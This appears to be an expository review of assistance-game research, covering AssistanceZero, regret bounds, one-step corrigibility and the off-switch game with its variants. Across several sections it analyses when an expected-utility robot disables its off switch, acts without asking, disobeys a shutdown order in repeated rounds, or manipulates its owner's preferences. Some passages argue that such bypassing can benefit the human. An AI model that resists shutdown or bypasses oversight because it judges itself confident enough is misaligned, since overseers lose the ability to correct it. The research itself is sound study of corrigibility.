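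Separate probabilities for each block can't represent the belief that a wall is either all stone or all wood, only that each block has an even chance of being either. This matters less than it might, because once the player places a stone block, a network trained on many houses can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall. The kitchen would be harder to split up this way because one wrong ingredient makes the whole meal worthless, so the value of a tomato depends on the other ingredients in the pot.

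Training took 500 rounds, each with 256 parallel games of 64 steps, or about 8.2 million steps. The search ran 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in evaluation, roughly the number an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can run in real time. Turning the search off during evaluation made no difference, so its benefit came from training. Without the recurrent part of the network, which carries information from one step to the next, the assistant contributed nothing.

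### Modelling the player

To develop their human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games played by five people. In half of the games, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the target. The researchers compared eight models of three kinds. Reward-based models select actions to build as efficiently as possible. Imitation models are trained to predict the recorded actions. A combined method called piKL runs a tree search guided by an imitation model, so it favours actions that are both useful and typical of people.

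The table gives the best-known measure of fit, cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone (lower is better), and the share of the house that each model completes by itself:

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Complete after 10 minutes | Complete after 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
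| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model built at close to human speed and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation model. When paired with the other human models, assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with reward-based models did worst.

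The piKL model plans as though its partner will do nothing, so its planning gives no value to teaching. Any teaching it does is imitated from the recorded games. AssistanceZero can therefore learn to interpret people's ordinary behaviour, including how they correct a partner, but it doesn't compute the mutual adaptation that Malik and colleagues found in the kitchen task.

### Results with simulated and real players

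When the imitation model played the human, AssistanceZero raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80% and cut the human's edits from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used the piKL model as the human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained like current commercial systems. The pretrained assistant learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated games, and acted when it was confident about what the human would do next. The fine-tuned assistant was the pretrained one, further trained to imitate the expert helper.

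| Assistant | House completed | Human edits | Built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This is a large difference, but the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those games, but more data might still have helped. They also didn't test full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The results therefore give little direct evidence that assistance games beat RLHF, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope assistance games will replace.

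In the study with real people, 16 participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Their average helpfulness ratings out of 5 were 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer edits with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). The sample is small, but the participants didn't know which assistant they had, and none of the houses had appeared in training. This is good evidence that an approximate solution can help real people, at least when the designers have a simulator and know what kind of thing people want.

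### Learning a shared code over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, provides guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference can change between rounds, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. No world state carries over between rounds, so the players mainly have to learn a code that connects her actions to useful responses.

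The human knows her preference, so after each round she can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned, but the assistant learns only the reward for the actions they took. This is still more than the robot learns in the original game, where it can't observe rewards. In practice, someone would have to report a score after every round, and the guarantees assume that this score is the true reward.

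The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares the players' total with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t; \theta_t)$$

The algorithms' regret grows more slowly than *T* for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over many rounds, the players' average reward is therefore guaranteed to approach at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

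This fraction comes from the maximum coverage problem. In a simple example, a person has three buttons and a machine has many possible responses, each of which satisfies some of her possible wishes. The best code assigns to the buttons the three responses that together satisfy the most wishes. Guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the optimum is NP-hard. Assistance games include this problem as a special case, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret for a larger α in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Particular games may be much easier.

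The same structure makes 63% achievable, because each extra response adds less when the others already satisfy many wishes, and efficient approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. In the proposed solution, the human uses one of these methods to plan for both players and rarely changes her plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each action she might take and adapts when her plan changes. Regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4).

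If the players start with a shared codebook, the human can encode a new policy for the assistant in a sequence of actions, and regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds with the codebook and 16 times as many without it.

The human has to run an optimisation algorithm over every possible policy for the assistant, while the assistant needs information only about its own actions and the rewards it observes. Real people won't do this optimisation, so the result mainly shows what two cooperating programs could achieve.

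The guarantees also fail if preferences can react to earlier play. An adversary could always pick the preference that the players currently communicate worst. With three preferences and two human actions, the players' regret for α = 1 would be at least T/6, no matter how they learned. People's wishes do respond to what an assistant does, though not usually adversarially. The paper leaves open the case of a long interaction about one lasting preference, which the original CIRL game describes.

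### One round of reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, also in July 2026, identify games in which a robot can resolve its uncertainty after a single human action. Their procedure, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, starts from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and adds one round in which each player takes the other into account:

1. H0 is a human who acts as if she were alone.
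2. R1 is a robot that interprets her actions on that assumption.
3. H2 is a human who chooses her action by predicting how R1 will respond.
4. R3 is a robot that interprets her actions as those of H2. This is the robot that actually acts.

The block-building case from earlier shows why this helps. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one costs 1. Suppose the robot's prior for A is 0.3, and R1 chooses between its actions with some noise (a Boltzmann model with β = 1). H2's expected rewards are then:

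| Goal | She places at the side | She places on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape A | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.08 | 1.76 |

H2 places her block at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. When R3 sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants A and places another one there.

The noise in R1 is necessary here. If R1 always took its best action, it would complete B whatever H2 did, so both of H2's actions would earn the same reward and she would have no reason to prefer either. A noisy R1 sometimes takes the right action, and her choice affects how often.

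R3 is certain only if it assumes that the human is perfectly rational. If it instead assumes that she is noisy with β = 1, a block at the side raises its probability for A only to 49%, and R3 still builds B. With β = 3, the probability rises to 79%.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the procedure gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable. In these games, no action is best for H2 under more than one goal, and a team in which H2 has to signal the goal does as well as one in which both players know it. The algorithm checks these conditions before it returns a policy. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions. But each goal needs its own signal, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The paperclip game isn't action-separable, because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three human actions.

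Their claim of corrigibility is narrow. They call R1 incorrigible in the short term because its prior can leave the human unable to stop it from building B. They call R3 "one-step corrigible" because the human can direct it to either shape with one action, provided its prior doesn't rule that shape out. She can therefore control which of the listed goals the robot pursues.

This is much less than the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set out. The block game has no off switch, and the robot can't deceive the person or modify itself, so the theorem can't establish anything about any of these. A person who wanted a third shape would have no action to convey it.

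Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that robots like R3 respond more to human actions whether or not the human model is accurate. That holds in this example, but the robot may respond to a signal the person never meant to give. Someone who wants B and thinks only about the task will half the time place her block at the side, and R3 will then build A. If everyone thinks only about the task and 30% of people want A, R3 builds the right shape 65% of the time, compared with 70% for R1 without noise.

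### What designers still have to supply

All of these methods require someone else to specify the form of the reward function. In the kitchen and the building game, the designers knew how θ determines the reward, and the assistant only had to learn the value of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach might be used to train a language model. Developers would collect task descriptions, prompt one model to play a person with such a task, and have another judge whether the conversation completed it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to reduce the incentive for deception, because fooling the simulated person wouldn't fool the judge. But the assistant would be optimising for the judge's interpretation of a short description, which may leave out much of what a real person wants.

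Designers also have to specify which goals are possible, either through a dataset like AssistanceZero's houses or through an explicit list like the one the one-round procedure needs. Language may make this easier. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that combines what a person says with what she does, because a predefined set of goals makes robots brittle in real interactions. In the paper's cooking example, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water. The robot fetches pasta, then asks whether she wants red or white sauce. It asks questions only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

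The human model may be the hardest part to supply for a general assistant. Eighteen recorded games were enough to model people placing blocks towards a target they could see. People who use an assistant for other tasks often don't have a fully specified goal, and they change how they behave as they learn what the assistant can do.

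## Why an uncertain assistant accepts being switched off

A household robot is about to clear some boxes out of its owner's garage. They probably hold junk, but they might hold things she wants to keep. She can switch the robot off, unless it disables the switch first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) reduces situations like this to a single-round assistance game and works out when the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

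The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce its plan and wait, so that she either presses the switch or lets it go ahead. Or it can switch itself off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 as the value of the robot being off. She knows U and the robot doesn't, so U plays the part of θ. Both players receive the same payoff:

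| Robot's choice | She would press the switch | She would let it proceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision matters only if the robot waits. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action of value U proceed. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, and the robot's best alternative is worth either E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The deference incentive is the difference:

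$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks that clearing the garage is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the owner presses the switch exactly when the boxes hold something she wants, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

Without the off switch, the robot's uncertainty wouldn't affect its behaviour, because it would do the same thing if it were certain that U = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds for any agent that can't learn more about its reward. The switch makes the uncertainty matter because the owner's decision is evidence about U.

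### Why waiting never loses with a rational human

A rational human lets the action proceed if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is at least as much as either acting or switching off would yield, whatever U is. The average for waiting therefore can't be lower than that of either alternative, so Δ is never negative.

The same comparison gives the size of Δ. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains from good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two benefits:

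$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

In the garage, the gains are 8 and the avoided losses are 4. Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad. High confidence makes Δ small but not zero. If the probability of the bad outcome is only 0.02, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8, so Δ is 0.4.

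Soares and colleagues had tried to modify a fixed utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown. The best they achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game strictly prefers to leave the switch working and has no reason to switch itself off.

### Learning from the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good published in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem and its assumptions. An agent is choosing among actions *f* and can first learn which of several possibilities *E* is true. If learning is free, the agent maximises expected utility, and it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then

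$$\sum_E p(E)\, \max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The left side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In the garage, the robot learns from the rational owner's decision whether U is positive. Its best option is worth 10 if she doesn't press the switch and 0 if she does. The probability-weighted average is 8, the same as the value of waiting.

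A switch that trips at random provides no such information. Suppose lightning would switch the robot off 20% of the time, as often as the rational owner would. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting, and Δ is −0.8. In general, if the action proceeds with a fixed probability *p* regardless of U, waiting is worth *p*E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0. The same holds if the robot models its owner as someone who presses the switch with a fixed probability, so it gains nothing by waiting for her decision.

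Neth doubts that real agents would satisfy Good's assumptions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence, since evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update badly may have good reason to refuse free information. These objections do little to weaken the basic result. When the human is rational and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting does at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, so the robot doesn't need to update on her decision and its attitude to risk hardly matters. The objections are more serious if the robot hears her answer and then makes its own choice, a distinction Neth also draws.

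### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner sometimes misremembers what is in the boxes. She makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the boxes hold junk or not, and the robot knows this rate. Waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e)(10) + 0.2\,e\,(-20) = 8 - 12e$$

When the rate *e* exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 4 from acting, so a robot that maximises her expected reward should clear the garage without giving her the chance to stop it.

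To see why, suppose *e* = 0.4 and she presses the switch. Either the boxes hold junk and she is mistaken (probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32), or they hold something she wants and she is right (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Given that she has pressed, the probability of junk is still about 73%, and clearing the garage is worth about 1.8 on average, so the robot would disagree with her decision even after taking it into account. In general, Δ is at least 0 exactly when the robot expects to agree with whatever she decides, once it has treated her decision as evidence.

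This case also shows how deferring differs from learning. If the robot could hear the owner's answer and still choose for itself, it would clear the garage either way, for an average payoff of 4. Listening would not make it worse off, as Good's theorem implies, but waiting at a working switch is worth only 3.2. Neth stresses that deferring provides information but takes away the robot's option of ignoring it.

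The error rate that the robot tolerates depends heavily on how confident it is. Neth discusses an example from Russell in which an assistant, unsure how much its user would like an expensive hotel, can book it or ask her. The table puts two versions of that example beside two versions of the garage, with "uniform" meaning that the assistant considers every value in the range equally likely:

| Belief about U | Acting | Waiting, no mistakes | Highest error rate at which it waits |
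| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garage: −20 with probability 0.2, otherwise +10 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Hotel: uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Garage: −20 with probability 0.02, otherwise +10 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| Hotel: uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In each row, the highest tolerable error rate is L/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from good actions and L is the expected loss from bad ones. For the less certain garage robot, this is 4/(8 + 4), or 1/3. This rate falls as L shrinks. Neth concludes that for any error rate above zero, some robot is confident enough to act without asking, so uncertainty about the objective doesn't guarantee deference.

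A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether to stop it, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot that is wrongly confident follows the same reasoning, and the calculation of Δ does not distinguish the two cases.

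### Wrongly stopping and wrongly permitting

A single error rate hides a difference between two kinds of mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalised the result to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability *p* that the action is good, the average gain *g* if it is, the average loss *l* if it isn't, and the probabilities *r*₊ and *r*₋ that the human decides correctly about good and bad actions. Waiting is worth

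$$p\, r_+\, g \;-\; (1-p)(1-r_-)\, l$$

The printed theorem has the probability of a correct decision in the last term where it should have the probability of a mistake, but the proof has it right. In the original garage example, the formula gives 8*r*₊ − 4(1 − *r*₋). Comparing this with the 4 from acting, the robot should wait as long as

$$8(1-r_+) \leq 4\,r_-$$

The left side is the loss from wrongly stopping good actions, and the right side is the gain from stopping bad ones. If the owner never stops the robot from throwing out junk, it has no reason to bypass her, however many keepsakes she lets it throw out, because it would have thrown them all out if it had acted without her. If she saves every keepsake but also wrongly saves more than half of the junk, the robot does better by acting without her. When the probability of a bad outcome is 0.02, this happens once she wrongly stops just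 over 4% of good actions.

A robot that maximises expected reward and is inclined to act counts every unnecessary stop as a reason not to consult people. This is awkward for a designer who wants people to stop a powerful machine whenever they are in doubt. If the robot is instead inclined to switch itself off, the only danger in consulting a person is that they permit something harmful.

Wängberg and colleagues derive their result by replacing the error-prone human with a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function and so deliberately picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to assume a human who minimises utility. The assumption does no harm here, because when there are only two options, any error means picking the worse one, whatever the reason. With three or more options,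 someone can make a mistake without picking the worst, so the substitution wouldn't carry over directly.

### A formula for the deference incentive

Splitting the value of waiting into two parts shows more generally what the robot gains and loses. Let μ be the mean of its belief about U. By the definition of covariance,

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)U] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U), U)$$

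If μ is at least 0, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves the covariance minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and what remains is the covariance minus |μ| times the probability that she lets the action proceed. In both cases, the probability is that of a correction, meaning that she overrides what the robot would have done on its own. So

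$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U), U) - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

With a rational owner in the original garage example, the covariance is 4.8 and the other term is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so Δ is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a version of this for a normally distributed belief with variance σ². The density *f* of a normal distribution satisfies (*u* − μ)*f*(*u*) = −σ²*f*′(*u*). Integrating by parts, with no boundary term because *f* vanishes at both ends and π stays between 0 and 1, gives

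$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U),U) = \int \pi(u)(u-\mu)f(u)\,du = \sigma^2\!\int \pi'(u)f(u)\,du = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

The term with |μ| is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came just as often but at random. The other term is what it expects to gain because they aren't random. π′ measures how much more likely the human is to permit an action when its value rises slightly, a rough measure of her rationality. The variance multiplies π′ because her judgement is more useful to a robot that is less certain of the action's value.

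Some numbers show how the terms compete. Suppose μ = 1, and the human judges the action by its true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ, much as Benavoli and colleagues assume:

| σ (robot's uncertainty) | τ (human's noise) | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|P(correction) | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.40 |
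| 2 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.327 | 0.32 |

When the human sometimes chooses wrongly, the less confident robot still defers to her, but the more confident one does not. If μ, the robot's expected value for the action, were exactly 0, the robot would never expect to lose by waiting for her, because it would have no preference between acting and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann form from earlier, which for this choice becomes π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−βU)). (Their β is the inverse of this one, so a larger value there means more mistakes.) A human who follows this model errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 1, she wrongly stops an action worth +0.5 about 38% of the time, but almost never permits one worth −20. The model therefore favors deference more than a flat error rate would, perhaps too much, because people also make mistakes when the stakes are high. *On Corrigibility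 and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports the same opposing effects of the agent's uncertainty and the human's assumed irrationality in games that also include an adversary.

### A robot that is certain

If the robot is certain that U has some value *u*, the definition of Δ becomes π(*u*)*u* − max(*u*, 0), or

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u > 0 \\ -|u|\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

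*The Off-Switch Game* appears to swap these two cases, although its conclusion is correct. If the robot is certain of its objective, Δ is never positive, and it is zero only if the human is sure to make the right decision. Such a robot is therefore at best indifferent to its off switch, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

A robot that replaced its belief about the garage with the average and treated U = 4 as a fact would act as soon as the owner's error rate rose above zero. A robot that kept its uncertainty would wait at any error rate up to 1/3. The average is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the uncertainty that the first robot discarded.

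Benavoli and colleagues simulated a similar comparison. The human in their model first tells the robot some of her preferences, for instance which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot learns from these and then decides whether to try a new recipe, stay with the old one, or leave the choice to her. They generated 1,000 utility functions at random and gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility function never deferred. Three others computed their uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy but made fairly similar decisions to one another. The theorem already implies that the single-estimate robot never defers, so the simulation is mainly useful as a sign that rough approximations of uncertainty may be good enough. However, the robots had the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is unlikely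 in practice.

*The Off-Switch Game* concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems from models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems risk disabling their own off switches. This is too broad, since it assumes a system that decides whether to defer by maximising expected utility under its beliefs about the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards, not from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. Wängberg and colleagues list three alternatives to uncertainty that don't depend on the agent believing that people know better than it does: making it indifferent to shutdown, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer to be off.

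### The cost of extra uncertainty

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might want to add more of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for a customer she hasn't met. She knows from market research how preferences vary among customers, and the robot will get a noisy signal of what this one wants. She can program the robot to treat the signal as noisier than it is, which keeps the robot unsure and so strengthens its incentive to defer.

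In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. Beyond a certain point, adding uncertainty kept raising Δ, the robot's incentive to let a human switch it off, but lowered the value the robot produced.

The garage example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the true probability of a bad outcome is 0.02 and the owner errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.4 on average and waiting 8.78. If the designer sets the robot's estimate of the probability to 0.2, the robot calculates 4 for acting and 6.8 for waiting, so it waits. The owner keeps control but loses an average of 0.62 per decision. That loss may be acceptable if the designer isn't sure about the 0.02 herself.

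Uncertainty can reduce the robot's value more when it must also choose what to propose. Suppose it has ten possible plans, of which the owner would like only one, and it is too unsure to tell them apart. Even if she never makes a mistake, she will reject nine out of ten proposals, so the robot is safe in this respect but almost useless. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more actions to choose from had to give up more value to reach a given level of Δ. They inferred that oversight is likely to be harder to maintain as decisions become more complex. The simulations use normally distributed preferences and a single decision, so they are good evidence that the trade-off exists but can't be used to estimate its size in a real system.

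### Limits of the one-round game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended the model to be as simple as possible and to represent situations that might involve many people, many machines, deception or physical force. They left repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model to later work. They also assumed the human acts at least roughly in line with some utility function.

The limitation they single out is that the robot's only source of information about U is the human's decision about the switch. Suppose the garage robot could learn for certain what the owner wants by looking inside the boxes. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 6.8, while disabling the switch, looking inside and then deciding is worth 8. The robot is still uncertain when it disables the switch, but her judgement is no longer the best way to reduce that uncertainty.

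The assistant also loses nothing by waiting in this game, and the human knows everything relevant to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real robot may lack a crucial fact that its owner knows, which would make an off switch useful even if the robot knew her preferences exactly. The robot may also know things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, when the two have different information, an optimal assistant sometimes avoids shutdown even though the human is perfectly rational.

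In the game, U is also fixed before the robot speaks. Neth observes that a proposal might change what the person wants, and worries that an assistant could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. A robot could first persuade its owner that she had no use for old keepsakes, then leave its off switch enabled and wait for her to approve throwing them out. This would satisfy the theorem but violate Soares and colleagues' condition against manipulation.

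## Repeated rounds, costly questions and unequal information

Later work on the off-switch game relaxed the assumptions that it lasts a single round and that asking the human has no drawback, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues recount in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Their own paper drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In each of these games, an assistant with perfectly sound beliefs can stop deferring, and the human is often better off as a result.

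### A hundred rounds instead of one

Suppose a robot helps its owner for 100 rounds and has two actions, *a* and *b*. Each *a* is worth −1 to her and each *b* is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know this. In each round it can act, propose an action, stay idle, or switch itself off, which ends the game. She answers a proposal by approving it or by telling the robot to shut down. The robot decides what to do after hearing her order, which no longer takes effect automatically.

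In the first round the robot proposes *a*, and its owner tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that *a* isn't worth doing. If this were the only round, it could do no better than 0, so it would have no reason to disobey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on but idle, then propose *b* in the next round. She approves, and the robot earns 99 instead of 0. Staying on is better even if the robot thinks *b* is probably bad. If it gives *b* a probability *q* of being good, staying on has an expected value of 99*q*, because a rational owner will reject *b* if it is bad.

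This doesn't show up in the single-round game, because idling and shutting down are equally good when no rounds follow. Here the disobedience helps the owner, who gave the order only because she had no other way to reject *a*. If she expected the robot to obey, she might even do better to accept *a* once, losing 1, so that the robot could go on to propose *b*.

The robot becomes obedient again if its owner can give a third reply, "wait", which means that it shouldn't do *a* but should stay on. A rational owner says this whenever some other action is worth doing. An order to shut down is then evidence that nothing the robot could do has positive value, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

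This repair works only if she never gives the order by mistake. Suppose *a* has turned out to be bad, the robot gives *b* an even chance of being worth +1 or −1, and the owner picks the wrong reply 1% of the time, independently in each round. After she orders a shutdown, there is still a 1% chance that *b* is good. The robot can stay on, ask about *b* in the next two rounds, and do *b* from then on only if she approves both times. This plan is worth about 0.95 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. A small error rate matters more when many rounds remain to gain from.

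### Plans that are hard to judge

A robot that works for many rounds can also propose a whole plan, such as sorting the boxes, asking about any with handwriting and throwing out the rest. If the owner approves or rejects the plan in advance, the game has only one round, with U as the value of the plan. The theorem from the one-round game then applies, provided she judges plans rationally.

People judge long plans worse than single actions. If the owner judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and one misjudged step is enough to make her verdict wrong, she will be wrong about a 41-step plan about 34% of the time. The less certain garage robot from earlier tolerated an error rate of at most 33%, so with the same stakes it would carry out this plan without asking.

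The owner could instead approve only plans in which the robot asks before every action. She can check for this without working out where the plan leads, and then she only has to judge one small step at a time. But small steps can be hard to judge. If the robot wants to send a string of bits over the internet, she may have no idea what will follow. It's also unclear what should count as a step, since "make paperclips" could mean running a factory or bending one piece of wire.

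### When asking has a price

Asking before every action takes up a lot of the owner's time. Let *c* be the cost of one question, in the same units as U. Waiting for her decision is now worth *c* less than before, so the robot asks only if

$$\Delta > c$$

In the garage example, Δ was 4 when the robot put the probability of a bad outcome at 0.2, and 0.4 when it put it at 0.02. If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.5, the robot asks in the first case and clears the garage without asking in the second. With a rational owner and these payoffs, it asks only when its estimate is above 0.025. If the same decision recurs, the robot can use one answer in all later rounds, so even with an estimate of 0.02 it may ask once before going ahead.

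The cost is part of the reward that both players share. If *c* correctly measures the owner's time and annoyance, she is better off on average when the robot doesn't ask. Few people would want a household robot that asks permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. But if the designer sets *c* too high, the robot will skip questions that she would gladly have answered. *The Oversight Game* mainly studies when people should spend their scarce attention on oversight, whereas most work on assistance games studies how a machine can find out what people want.

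### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

In the original game, acting without asking means bypassing the off switch, but a robot that skips a question about a mug may still stop as soon as its owner tells it to. The robot in the 100-round game disobeys an order to shut down, but it then sits idle and asks about something else rather than doing *a*. A strict definition counts both robots as incorrigible, although neither is close to causing a catastrophe.

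The case for treating corrigibility as a matter of degree is that small, reasonable changes to the game break the strict property, but what remains may still prevent the worst outcomes. On this view, researchers should define a looser property and try to bound the harm that a machine with that property could do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related change by requiring agents not to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may depend on the situation. It also drops the requirement that agents not cause such requests, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

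The main objection is that these examples leave out the more serious problem of misspecification, an error in what the robot takes for granted. A human's mistakes do little damage if the robot knows exactly how she errs and its prior includes what she really wants. Assuming that she is rational, and that the robot knows it, is a convenient way to rule out misspecification. In an assistance game, people can correct the robot's beliefs about the reward but not the way it forms them. The reply is that the claim was only about some of the behaviour in these examples, and that nobody has shown optimal robots usually fail this gently.

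The objection seems right about what matters most. The idle robot is harmless because its beliefs are sound and its owner will reject any bad proposal. But even with sound beliefs, the failure isn't always mild. The garage robot's owner errs 40% of the time, and if the robot could choose after hearing her answer, it would clear the garage even though she had just told it not to.

### What each player can see

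Garber and colleagues model unequal information by drawing a state of the world at random and giving each player some private evidence about it. The rest works as in the original off-switch game, with a rational human, no penalty for asking the human and a single round.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

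| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

The best pair of policies has the assistant run legacy code at once and wait only with modern code. She makes the same decisions as before, and the average payoff is

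$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3 - 1 + 0 + 5) = \tfrac{7}{4}$$

Acting without her changes the outcome in only one of the four cases, legacy code on version 1.0, where she would have stopped code that works. So she is better off, at least by these payoffs, when the assistant doesn't defer to her. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always wait for her decision, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

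Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant's observation adds no information to the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. The original off-switch game is an example, because the human there knows everything the robot knows. If the human's observation adds no information to the assistant's, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. Both results hold even if neither player sees the whole state.

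### Remedies that reduce deference

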